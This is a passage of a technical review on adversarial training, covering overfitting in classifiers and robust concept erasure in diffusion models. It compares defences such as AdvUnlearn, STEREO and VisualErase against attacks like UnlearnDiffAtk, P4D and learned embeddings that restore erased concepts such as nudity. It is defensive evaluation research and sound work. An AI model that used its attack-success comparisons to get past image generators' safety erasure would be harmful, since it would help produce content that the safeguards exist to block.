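The simplest remedy is a smaller step. In the toy case, a step of ε/2 lands exactly on the peak. On CIFAR-10, with early stopping in both cases, Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised accuracy under PGD from 36.35% to 45.35% by reducing the step from 8/255 to 7/255, without randomness. A random start with a step of 10/255 gave nearly the same accuracy, 45.60%.

They conclude that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. With a step of size α, d pixel values and clipping to the allowed range, they prove that

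```
average length  ≤  √d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )
```

For α = 1.25ε, the bound is 0.89 · ε · √d. At ε = 8/255, this corresponds to a change of about 7/255 in every pixel value. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the linear approximation holds.

The toy case also reproduces the effect of step size in the table. If the start is random between −ε and ε, half of the starts lie below 0. A step of ε moves these to points spread evenly between 0 and ε, where the average harm is 2/3. A step of 2ε moves them all to ε or beyond, clipping returns them to ε, and the attack again measures no harm.

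On CIFAR-10, a random start with a moderate step size raised the largest radius at which single-step training works only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was 0%. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed at large enough radii, so raising the number of steps from one to two reduces the risk but does not remove it.

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds a penalty to the training loss:

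```
penalty = average over images x and random η of [ 1 − cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η ) ]
```

The penalty discourages the curvature that makes the single step fail. It prevented the collapse at radii up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long because computing the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient.

According to Teymourian and colleagues, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) increased the random noise and stopped clipping the result. Without clipping, noise between −ε and ε plus a step of ε has a typical size of √(1/3 + 1) · ε ≈ 1.15ε per pixel value, which is larger than a plain single step. If the noise helped only by shortening the perturbation, this method should have done worse. Varying the distance at which training measures the harm probably also matters, at least when the attack takes only one step.

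Wong and colleagues also recommend a check that takes little compute. At the end of each epoch, they attack one batch of training images with five steps of PGD and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Teymourian and colleagues based their remedy, SORA, on a measurement called PertAlign, which compares the gradients before and after the attack step. Ordinary single-step training already computes both gradients, so the comparison takes almost no extra time. In one run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the single-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

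SORA also uses these gradients to choose the next step size. If v is the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, the largest step becomes

```
α* = α₀ / (1 − v),   up to a fixed maximum
```

In the toy case, the slope is 4/ε at the start and −4/ε after a trial step of ε. This gives v = −1 and α* = ε/2, which is exactly at the peak. SORA then draws the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*, so the model cannot adapt to one distance. The researchers used the same settings for every dataset and architecture and report that SORA consistently prevented the collapse.

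*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) avoids noise by adapting the norm that shapes the single step. The method takes 1.02 times as long as plain single-step training. When a noisy start and a consistency term were added, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a percentage point of the best single-step methods.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) studies the weights instead of the attack. Pan saved checkpoints as often as every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. An exponential moving average of the weights, updated after every batch, stayed 44% to 46% accurate under attack throughout.

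Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The toy case has the same kind of path, since increasing a and b together leaves a − b unchanged. Training does not counteract movement along such a path, so random drift can carry the weights far, and averaging cancels much of that drift.

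Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than a threshold. It eliminated collapse in every run of a training method that otherwise collapsed in half of its runs. On CIFAR-100, the method with resets slightly outperformed the multi-step reference with roughly half the computation. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the weights drift in a consistent direction and pull the average with them.

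One of Pan's measurements casts doubt on short checks like the one Wong and colleagues recommend, because it shows that a weak multi-step check can miss a collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD broke the model.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that multi-step training also overfits, but more slowly. The table shows the share of test images their classifiers misclassified under PGD, so lower is better.

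| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest test error under attack came shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100. After that, error under attack kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves, but test error still rose by the same amount and its minimum was higher. Larger networks were more robust but showed the same gap between the best checkpoint and the last.

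Early stopping recovered almost all of the robustness lost to overfitting. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, measured robustness on them during training, and kept the best checkpoint. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set. When they trained to the end instead, the error was 48.8% with cutout, which hides patches of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends images. Only adding unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, with an error of 40.2% at the best checkpoint.

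Later research supports the view that too little data is a large part of the cause. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 million generated images. Adding these images moved the best checkpoint from around epoch 86 of 400 to the end of training, and early stopping then made little difference. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorisation and sharp loss landscapes as the main suspected causes, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

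A landscape is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020 and which *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lists among the remedies, attacks the weights as well as the input:

```
minimise over θ:  maximum over small v of [ loss under attack, with weights θ + v ]
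```

Suppose two sets of weights both have a training loss of 0.3, and the worst small change to the weights raises the first loss to 0.9 and the second to 0.35. Weight perturbation favors the second set, while ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them. Weight perturbation would probably not prevent the collapse that Pan describes if training used a single-step attack, because that attack's loss hardly changes along the path to the collapsed weights.

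Catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting seem to be distinct failures. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting, but robustness on test images was still slightly worse after more than 30 epochs. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that the two share a mechanism, because in both cases the classifier stops using features that several classes have in common. A method that erases one concept has no set of classes, so this explanation does not directly apply to it.

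### Whether single-step erasure could collapse

The published evidence is limited. Zhang and colleagues compared the one-step and 30-step versions of AdvUnlearn and found that the one-step version was modestly less robust, with no sign of a collapse. Their multi-step test attack should have exposed a collapse, but they tested only one concept and only the finished models. Nobody knows what attack success rate (ASR) a collapsed AdvUnlearn would have, because finding out would require a run that trains the text encoder with retain prompts and no attack.

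A high final ASR would not prove a collapse either. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, S-GRACE without its semantic term was about as easy to break as plain ESD, probably because the attack was poor from the start. Distinguishing a poor attack from a collapse requires measurements during training, and neither paper reports ASR at that stage.

Some features of concept erasure make a collapse less likely:

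- Training is short. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapse at epoch 23 came after roughly 9,000 weight updates, assuming batches of 128 images, and SORA's example came after about 3,800. AdvUnlearn makes 1,000 updates and S-GRACE 200.
- AdvUnlearn has no hard radius. Its attack starts from a new random vector each time and does not end on a fixed boundary, so the model has no single distance to adapt to. If the step is as small as 0.001, the loss is also probably close to linear over that distance.

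Other features of concept erasure make catastrophic overfitting more likely. A classifier that overfits this way has to distort its loss surface around tens of thousands of images. An erasure method attacks only one concept prompt, so distorting the loss there to hide harmful inputs from the attack should be easier. Fresh timesteps and noise add some variety, but this is weak protection, since classifiers overfit catastrophically even when trained on many different images.

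Starting from a pretrained model could help or hurt. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a simple network with random initial weights has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and measured 0.85 in a deeper one. Single-step training of a classifier therefore begins with an accurate attack. An erasure method begins with a denoiser or text encoder already trained on millions of captions, and with a squared-distance loss that is curved from the start. High alignment is not guaranteed there, so the single-step attack may be inaccurate even in the first iteration.

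A one-step version of R.A.C.E. with a step of 0.1 or more would be the riskiest design. It would move nearly all 59,136 numbers in the text embedding to the edge of a fixed range, much as the attacks did in the classifier experiments that collapsed. R.A.C.E. also trains for 3,000 updates, close to the number after which SORA's example failed. R.A.C.E. avoids this risk by taking ten steps of 0.025.

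### Whether erasure could overfit slowly

Robust overfitting depends on a distinction between training data and unseen data, which has to be defined for an erased concept. Training robustness can mean resistance to the inner attack when it is rerun with its training settings on the concept prompt and newly drawn latents. Held-out robustness can mean the attack success rate (ASR) of a multi-step attack on prompts about the concept that were not used in training, with a classifier used to detect the concept in complete images.

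Robust overfitting seems more likely to appear on new prompts than on new latents. Training can draw unlimited timesteps and noises, so the model has little opportunity to memorise latents. This resembles the classifier trained with 20 million generated images, where robust overfitting nearly disappeared. But AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. attack only the name of the concept, so the model could keep getting better at resisting attacks near "nudity" while becoming less resistant to other descriptions.

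S-GRACE has the clearest opportunity for memorisation, because each round makes 50 weight updates on the same eight attack embeddings, with no latents to add variety. The next round uses new embeddings, which limits the damage. Short training and a small learning rate of 0.00001 also help. Neither S-GRACE nor AdvUnlearn lists a learning-rate reduction like the one after which the classifiers began to overfit.

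The retain loss could also cause a slow rise in ASR, because it keeps pulling the model toward its original predictions. Once the erasure loss is small, a retain prompt related to the erased concept may gradually restore part of that concept. Zhang and colleagues saw a higher ASR with unfiltered retain prompts and with a larger weight γ. As the held-out ASR rises, the inner attack should fail more and more often if the cause is robust overfitting, but start to succeed again if the retain loss is restoring the concept.

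### A monitoring procedure

No erasure paper discussed here tests a procedure for catching these failures, but the classifier results suggest one. For a run of about 1,000 updates, it could look like this:

1. Before training, write about 50 validation prompts that describe the concept in varied ways, and about 50 harmless prompts that are not among the retain prompts. Keep both apart from the final test prompts. Use the original model to prepare 16 latents at timesteps spread over the whole range, and store them together with fixed random starts for the attack.
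2. Every 10 updates, compute the cosine between the attack's gradient before and after its step, on the same latent.
3. Every 50 updates, save a checkpoint. Run the training attack and a stronger version with at least 30 small steps on the stored latents, and record how close each comes to the original model's prediction for the concept.
4. Every 250 updates, run a text-based attack such as UnlearnDiffAtk on the validation prompts and generate the images. Compare the images for the harmless prompts with the original model's.

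PertAlign needs no extra gradient computation for classifiers because the attack and the outer update use the same loss. In AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. the two losses differ, so the comparison in step 2 needs one extra gradient of the attack loss.

The stronger attack should use the same search space and distance limit as the training attack, so that any difference in their success rates comes from how well they search. If the training method has no distance limit, one has to be set for the check. A stronger attack with a larger limit would succeed more often even against a model that has not overfit.

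At R.A.C.E.'s rate of about 0.18 seconds per attack step, attacking 16 latents for 30 steps each takes about a minute and a half. Twenty such checks would add about half an hour. The text-based attack is much slower, so it runs only four times.

Small validation sets also produce noisy results. With 50 prompts and an ASR of 20%, the standard error is about 5.7 points. Reusing the same prompts and image seeds at each check reduces the noise, but a five-point rise at one check is still weak evidence of overfitting. A rise of more than ten points, or one that persists over two checks, is worth investigating.

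| Situation | Training attack | Stronger attack | ASR on validation prompts | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic overfitting | Keeps failing | Suddenly succeeds | Jumps | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use smaller or more steps |
| Robust overfitting | Fails more and more | Fails more and more | Rises slowly | Keep the best checkpoint and attack more varied prompts |
| Retain loss restores the concept | Succeeds again | Succeeds again | Rises slowly | Filter the retain prompts or lower γ |
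| Attack never worked | Fails from the start | Fails or succeeds | High throughout | Change the attack |
| Concept erased | Fails after early successes | Fails | Low and steady | Stop |

A falling gradient cosine is an early warning of the first situation. In Pan's runs, a similar cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. The best checkpoint to return to is therefore one from before the cosine began to fall, which may be several checks back. Because the collapse happens at the batch level, one check at the end of an erasure run is not enough to find its cause.

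Pan's reset to averaged weights needs a change to work here. The average keeps 99.95% of its old value at each update, so after 1,000 updates the starting weights would still make up 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, of it. In concept erasure the starting weights are those of the original model, so a reset would probably bring the concept back. An average that keeps 98% covers roughly the last 50 updates and avoids this, but it would also follow a collapse more quickly. Resetting to a saved checkpoint is simpler.

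### When the attack stops finding the concept

Among these methods, only S-GRACE provides round-by-round evidence. After the second of its four rounds, its training-time attack no longer found churches or Van Gogh's style. The finished models also resisted UnlearnDiffAtk, so the training-time attack probably failed because little of these concepts remained to find.

This suggests stopping when the attack no longer succeeds, instead of after a fixed number of rounds. Later updates train the model on embeddings that no longer represent the concept, so they can do little for robustness and may distort whatever those embeddings do represent. After erasing churches, S-GRACE's FID was 15.97, compared with 14.05 for the original model. After erasing Van Gogh, it was 13.87, slightly better than the original, so extra rounds do not always reduce quality. Without an FID for each round, we can't tell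 how much of the increase for churches came after the second round.

For nudity, by contrast, the images from the attack embeddings still matched the concept well on average over all four rounds, which suggests that there was still something to erase in the later rounds. The number of rounds should therefore depend on the concept.

A failed attack is weak evidence by itself, partly because each round has only eight embeddings. If none of the eight brings the concept back, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. With 32 failures, the limit falls to about 9%. S-GRACE generates 32 embeddings in only 1.2 minutes, so a larger check before stopping takes little time.

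The attack may also have become worse at searching. In the revised version of the paper, the semantic term compares the attack embedding with the concept's prompt using only the original, frozen text encoder, so training does not affect it. In later rounds it keeps pulling the attack toward the area around the concept's name, which earlier rounds have already erased, and only the noisy single-sample term reflects the current model. Before stopping, a designer could rerun the attack without the semantic term, using ten or more samples per step and starting from varied descriptions of the concept.

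For violence and illegal activity, S-GRACE's attack did not find the concept in any round. Stopping after the first failed round would have ended training immediately and left the concept in place. This stopping rule should therefore apply only if the same attack succeeded against the model before erasure and the ASR on the validation prompts has fallen.

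## Testing whether the training attack was strong and broad enough

When a test attack brings the concept back, the inner attack either searched too weakly and missed inputs within its limits, or had a search space too small to contain the inputs that work. More steps, more noise samples or better starting points can fix a weak search. A search space that is too small needs a larger radius, more centres or a different kind of perturbation.

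Suppose the input is a single number, the concept's name is at 0, and the inner attack may move up to 0.5 away. After training, the model still draws the concept at 0.45 and at 1.3. An attack of five steps of 0.05 stops at 0.25 and finds neither, although nine steps would have reached 0.45. No number of steps would reach 1.3, because the projection moves any point beyond 0.5 back to 0.5.

### Separating the two faults

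To check the search, the designer attacks the finished model with the same perturbation, radius and loss as in training, but with more steps, several random starts and latents from the whole range of timesteps. To check the search space, the designer uses an attack that changes a different input or travels farther. The two results have to be read together:

| Stronger attack, same search space | Attack with a different search space | Likely fault |
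|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | None that these tests can find |
| Succeeds | Fails | Weak search |
| Fails | Succeeds | Search space too small |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Weak search, and perhaps a small space as well |

In the last case, it makes sense to repair the search first and test again. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE also need a fixed radius before this check, as they do before checks during training.

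Monitoring during training can include the first check, but none of the erasure papers discussed here reports it for a finished model. The closest evidence is in Li and colleagues' tests of AEGIS. P4D takes its guidance from the original model, as AEGIS's one-step training attack does, but it searches much longer and ends with real tokens. It recovered Van Gogh's style from AEGIS on 36% of prompts, compared with 12% for UnlearnDiffAtk. P4D was the stronger test in that paper, so this gap doesn't show that AEGIS's training search was weak. The gap was just as wide for ESD, which has no inner attack (62% and 36%).

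### AdvUnlearn under four test attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn on six concepts with attacks that search different spaces. Besides UnlearnDiffAtk, they used PEZ and PH2P, which search for a whole prompt that matches a target picture, and CCE, which inserts one learned token embedding into the test prompts.

| Erased concept | UnlearnDiffAtk | PEZ | PH2P | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
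| Nudity | 21.13% | 3.52% | 5.63% | 39.44% |
| Van Gogh | 2% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Church | 6% | 2% | 4% | 36% |
| Parachute | 14% | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| Tench | 4% | 0% | 2% | 24% |
| Garbage truck | 8% | 4% | 6% | 44% |

The learned-embedding attack had the highest ASR for every concept, 18 to 36 points above UnlearnDiffAtk. A designer who ran only the three token-based attacks would have concluded that AdvUnlearn had almost completely erased Van Gogh's style.

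Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger search space of continuous embeddings. But a larger space does not guarantee a higher ASR, because the quality of the search matters too. The set of all prompts includes every prompt that UnlearnDiffAtk can build, yet PEZ, which searches whole prompts, had an ASR of only 3.52% for nudity.

The comparison between UnlearnDiffAtk and the learned-embedding attack is somewhat cleaner. According to *SuMa* (2025), which proposes another robust erasure method, both attacks optimise the same objective but differ in how they obtain the final token. The learned-embedding attack uses the optimised vector directly, while UnlearnDiffAtk needs extra work to end with real tokens. However, the learned-embedding attack learns one embedding for all prompts, while UnlearnDiffAtk tunes its tokens to each prompt, so the attacks differ in more than the space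 they search.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that textual inversion can represent objects that a model never saw in training. An attack with that ability may be teaching the model the concept again instead of finding what erasure left behind. A useful control is to try the attack on an object that was absent from the model's training data. If the attack can make the model draw that object, part of its success on erased concepts comes from teaching.

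### The same attack against four defences

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* applies the learned-embedding attack to four robust methods, with nudity as the erased concept. The table also includes the UnlearnDiffAtk results from the same paper.

| Method | What the training attack searches | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R.A.C.E. | Text embedding, within a radius of 0.1 | 47.00% | 71.13% |
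| AdvUnlearn | Token embedding, 30 samples | 21.13% | 57.75% |
| S-GRACE | Token embedding, one sample | 12.68% | 59.86% |
| STEREO | Token embedding, learned as in the test attack | 30.99% | 5.63% |

The last column corresponds to 101, 82, 85 and 8 successful attacks out of 142 prompts. STEREO allows by far the fewest, but ranks only third under UnlearnDiffAtk. S-GRACE ranks first under UnlearnDiffAtk and third under the learned-embedding attack.

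An independent comparison in *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between STEREO and AdvUnlearn. On nudity, learned-embedding attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 0.7% against STEREO. On Van Gogh, they succeeded 44% of the time against AdvUnlearn and 4% against STEREO.

It is tempting to conclude that STEREO resists the attack because it trained on a larger search space. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but these experiments don't isolate it, for several reasons:

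- AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE also search continuous token embeddings, so the kind of input is the same. The methods differ in how far the embedding can travel, where it goes in the prompt and how long the search runs.
- STEREO trains on embeddings from the same procedure that the test uses. Its 5.63% may show resistance to a familiar attack more than breadth.
- The methods change different weights. AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE train the text encoder and leave the U-Net intact, so an embedding only has to get past the encoder. R.A.C.E. trains the U-Net.
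- The outer losses, the targets and the prompts that protect other concepts all differ.

The S-GRACE paper offers a different explanation, that the learned-embedding attack captures the concept better because it uses many more samples than a single-sample training attack. The results fit this poorly, since AdvUnlearn draws 30 samples per attack and S-GRACE draws one, but their learned-embedding ASRs differ by only three prompts. The number of samples may still matter at the much larger scale of a full textual inversion.

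STEREO's results are also a counterexample to the relaxation argument. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses real tokens, succeeded on 44 prompts, while the learned-embedding attack succeeded on only 8, possibly because STEREO searches for an embedding that works across prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk can exploit the details of each prompt.

A decisive experiment would change only the inner attack. S-GRACE is a convenient base because a full run takes four minutes. The designer would keep its outer loss, choice of weights to train and number of embeddings, and train one model with the short single-sample search, one with the same search using 100 samples, and one with a long textual inversion. The designer would then run every test attack on each model. If only the textual-inversion model resisted the learned-embedding attack, distance or the use of real pictures would be a better explanation than the number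 of samples.

### How STEREO works

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *STEREO*, argue that earlier robust methods fail because they do not search the embedding space thoroughly for "blind spots", the inputs that still produce the concept after erasure. They also hold that adversarial training, used as the whole method, sacrifices too much image quality. STEREO therefore uses it only to find the blind spots and erases the concept in a separate stage:

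```
stage 1 (search thoroughly enough):
    repeat:
        learn a token embedding that brings the concept back
        update the model to erase that embedding

stage 2 (robustly erase once):
    erase the concept in a single round of fine-tuning,
    with anchor concepts in the objective
```

The updates in stage 1 keep the search from returning to the same place. Suppose inputs near 0, 3 and 7 all produce the concept, and the search always finds the one closest to 0. Without an update, every search returns 0. Once an update suppresses the concept near 0, the next search finds 3, and after another update the next one finds 7. AdvUnlearn also searches again after every update, but its searches are short, while STEREO runs a full textual inversion each time.

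Stage 2 erases the concept once, using what the search found. Its objective is compositional, meaning it combines the denoiser's predictions for several concepts. ESD's target is a simple case, built from the predictions for an empty prompt and for the concept's name. STEREO adds anchors, which are harmless concepts that help preserve the rest of the model. Erasing once should also avoid the distortions that accumulate in ordinary adversarial training as each round updates the model.

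In the S-GRACE paper's timings, STEREO took 40 minutes, most of it spent on the search. Xiang and colleagues measured 30 minutes in total for STEREO on an Nvidia H100 graphics card. Both times are far below AdvUnlearn's, so a thorough search does not have to be slow if the method runs it only a few times.

Srivatsan and colleagues report that STEREO largely preserves image quality, but other teams have found a noticeable loss. The table below gives this loss as the rise in FID over the original model in each paper.

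| Erased concept | S-GRACE paper | Li and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.7 |
| Van Gogh | 2.14 | 3.72 | 1.8 |
| Church | – | 3.87 | – |
| Taylor Swift | – | – | 4.3 |

The three teams' results on nudity agree closely. Erasing Van Gogh with AdvUnlearn's text encoder raised FID by only 0.01 in the S-GRACE paper and 0.1 in Xiang and colleagues' tests, so STEREO's resistance to learned embeddings clearly comes with a greater loss of image quality than AdvUnlearn's when the target is a painter's style. The comparison is more mixed for nudity, where STEREO had a slightly higher FID than AdvUnlearn in both papers but followed prompts more closely, with a better CLIP score (25.3 against 24.1 in Xiang and colleagues' tests).

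The loss may be greatest for narrow concepts, such as one type of truck or one person's face. *SuMa* addresses these by building one subspace for the erased concept and another for a similar concept, then mapping the first onto the second. A model that has erased "garbage truck" this way draws a semi-trailer truck instead. The paper reports an ASR comparable to STEREO's with better image quality.

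### Why published numbers cannot simply be ranked

The same test attack on the same erased concept can produce very different results in different papers. These are four papers' ASRs for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Method | Zhang and colleagues | S-GRACE paper | Li and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% | 39.8% |
| ESD | 73.24% | 80.00% | 73.24% | 5.6% |
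| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 21.13% | 64.79% | 0.7% |
| STEREO | – | 30.99% | 14.08% | 0.0% |

STEREO looks worse than AdvUnlearn in the second column and much better in the third. Its two results, 30.99% and 14.08%, correspond to 44 and 20 successful attacks out of 142. The gap between them is about three and a half standard errors, too large to attribute to chance.

One paper using a stricter test wouldn't explain the difference either, because the order reverses under P4D, with 29.58% in the S-GRACE paper and 45.77% in Li and colleagues' tests. For Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded against STEREO in the S-GRACE paper but succeeded on 30% of prompts in Li and colleagues' tests. The S-GRACE team reran STEREO under its own settings, so the two papers may well have tested differently trained copies of the model.

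AdvUnlearn's row has a simpler explanation, which is that Li and colleagues tested the version that trains the U-Net, while the other columns show the version that trains the text encoder. In their main table for nudity, they also pair the U-Net version's ASR with what appear to be the text encoder version's FID and CLIP score (19.34 and 0.290), the same mix-up as in their ablation table. With the U-Net version's FID of 19.88, AEGIS's FID advantage would grow slightly, from 1.91 to 2.45. The CLIP comparison has no clear basis, because Zhang and colleagues give no CLIP score for the U-Net version when they compare the two versions.

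Results vary even among papers that test the text-encoder version of AdvUnlearn. The learned-embedding attack succeeded against it on 39.44% of nudity prompts in Zhang and colleagues' tests, 49.3% in Xiang and colleagues' and 57.75% in the S-GRACE paper. On Van Gogh prompts, it succeeded 28% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 44% in Xiang and colleagues'.

The same attack name can also refer to two different tests. AdvUnlearn's ASR under P4D is 19.72% in the S-GRACE paper, where the attack optimises its prompts, but 1.10% in *TEA*, which uses a fixed set of prompts generated by the P4D tool. The fixed set imitates an attacker without access to the model, and it is a much weaker test because its prompts do not adapt to the defence.

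### How the judge changes the result

Most teams use NudeNet, an automatic detector of body parts, to decide whether an image contains nudity. S-GRACE counts detections with a confidence of at least 0.45, while *TEA* mostly uses 0.6, which will tend to give lower rates. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit images, so they replaced it with a vision-language model that looks for recognisable explicit nudity. This probably explains much of the difference in their column, where even the original model reaches only 39.8%.

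Xiang and colleagues also report a puzzling baseline, which they do not explain. The learned-embedding attack succeeded on 3.5% of prompts against the original model and on 46.5% against ESD, but it should not be harder to produce nudity with a model that has never undergone erasure. Until someone explains this result, the 49.3% for AdvUnlearn is more useful as evidence that the model can still draw nudity than as a measure of how much of the concept survived.

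Judges can err on other concepts too. After Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift's likeness, a celebrity detector still counted eight successful attacks across Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk. The researchers inspected the eight images and found no recognisable resemblance to her in any.

Image quality scores have the same problem. *TEA* leaves the original model's FID blank and reports lower values for methods that change the model less, which suggests that it computes FID against the original model's images instead of photographs. If so, its FID of 13.96 can't be compared with the 14.05 that the S-GRACE paper reports for an unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4.

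Rankings are most reliable within a single table for which one team ran every method. Across papers, changes relative to the original model are more informative than raw values, as STEREO's FID for nudity shows. A designer who wants to claim an improvement should rerun the baselines with the same prompts, judge and attack budget, and report the number of successful attacks as well as the percentage.

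### Attacks that use no text

All the inner attacks in this field change the text input. Xiang and colleagues also used their own probe, TINA+, which needs no text. It inverts pictures of the concept, meaning it looks for starting noise from which the denoiser can reproduce them without a prompt.

| Erased concept | Original model | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 76% | 68% | 46% | 0% |
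| Nudity | 42.4% | 44.9% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Taylor Swift | 100% | – | 94% | 6% |

For nudity, neither robust method did better than the original model, even though STEREO resisted almost every text-based attack. A larger ε or a longer search over embeddings probably would not have helped much, because the probe doesn't use the path that the inner attack trains the model to block.

VisualErase has no inner attack. Its training data are pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one edited to remove it, such as a painting in Van Gogh's style and a realistic version of the same scene. The program adds noise n to the first picture's latent z and computes which noise prediction would lead the denoiser to the second picture's latent z′:

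```
zₜ     = a · z + s · n
target = ( zₜ − a · z′ ) / s
```

Here a and s are the weights on the picture and the noise at timestep t. Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 in the first picture and 0.5 in the edited picture, with a = 0.8, s = 0.6 and noise n = 0.2. Then zₜ is 0.92 and the target is about 0.87. If the model predicts 0.87, removing that noise gives (0.92 − 0.52) / 0.8 = 0.5, the value in the edited picture.

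VisualErase trains the model towards this target both with the picture's prompt and with an empty prompt. Training with the empty prompt was much more effective against the text-free probe. With Van Gogh erased, the probe succeeded in 66% of cases after training with only the picture's prompt and in 2% after training with only the empty prompt. Training with both prompts lowered this to 0%, but FID was still 22.0. Adding a retain loss on the edited pictures reduced FID to 14.7.

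The method also withstood the six text-based attacks for Van Gogh's style and almost all of them for nudity. Erasing the style took 14.2 minutes, about half as long as STEREO took, not counting the work of obtaining suitable pictures. The method's training resembles the text-free test more closely than training with any inner attack on text does, so a fair assessment needs tests from other teams.

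Only someone with the model's weights and pictures of the concept can run the text-free probe, so how much its result matters as an attack depends on the threat model. The result is more useful as evidence that text-based training leaves the denoiser's ability to draw the concept largely in place.

### Erasure without an optimised attack in *TEA*

The discriminator in *TEA* learns to tell the text encoder's output for prompts with the concept from its output for similar harmless prompts, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Training for nudity uses only 250 pairs. The paper justifies the approach with a bound:

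```
risk on concept prompts  ≤  risk on harmless prompts  +  ½ · d
```

The risk is the probability that the model draws the concept, and d measures how well the best classifier of a given type can separate concept prompts from harmless ones. If that classifier flags 60% of the concept prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, then d is 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1, and the bound allows the risk to be about 50 percentage points higher on concept prompts. If the classifier can't tell the two groups apart, d is 0.

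The bound covers the average over a distribution of prompts, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. It therefore does not guarantee robustness, which has to be tested. On fixed sets of adversarial prompts, the average ASR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 1.14% for *TEA* and 1.38% for AdvUnlearn, a negligible difference, but *TEA* had the better CLIP score (30.72 against 29.17). Under UnlearnDiffAtk, which adapts to the model, *TEA* had the lowest ASR of the methods compared for nudity, and an ASR of 4% in a separate test on erased celebrities. All these attacks produce text, and *TEA*, like AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE, leaves the image generator unchanged, so a learned-embedding attack would be the most informative next test.

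### Results on other generators

Most of the evidence so far comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Studies of later models use different kinds of inner attack and tests of very different difficulty, so their results don't form a single trend.

| Generator | Method | Inner attack | Test for nudity | ASR, original → erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AEGIS | One carried-over step | UnlearnDiffAtk | 97.18% → 26.76% |
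| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | AdvUnlearn (U-Net) | Learned prefix | UnlearnDiffAtk | 97.18% → 58.45% |
| SDXL | S-GRACE | Ten steps, one sample | Ordinary prompts | 11.33% → 5.42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | *TEA* | None (discriminator) | Fixed adversarial prompts | 42.79% → 7.49% |

AEGIS also lost robustness on Stable Diffusion 2.1 for concepts other than nudity. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, its ASR rose from 12% to 28% for Van Gogh and from 6% to 16% for churches. Li and colleagues suspect that the newer model's different text encoder and training data entangle concepts more. They report that every method lost robustness on these two concepts, but AdvUnlearn's ASR for churches fell from 58% to 44%. A mismatch in the training attack could also contribute. AEGIS uses a step size of 0.001 on both models, which would make the attack stronger or weaker on the newer one if its token embeddings have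 a different typical length.

S-GRACE erased nudity from SDXL, a larger U-Net model with two text encoders, but trained only the first encoder. The test used the 4,703 I2P prompts without any attack. The original model produced nudity about 533 times, ESD 483 times and S-GRACE 255 times. So much nudity may have remained because the second encoder still passes its original output to the U-Net. S-GRACE leaves joint training of both encoders for future work.

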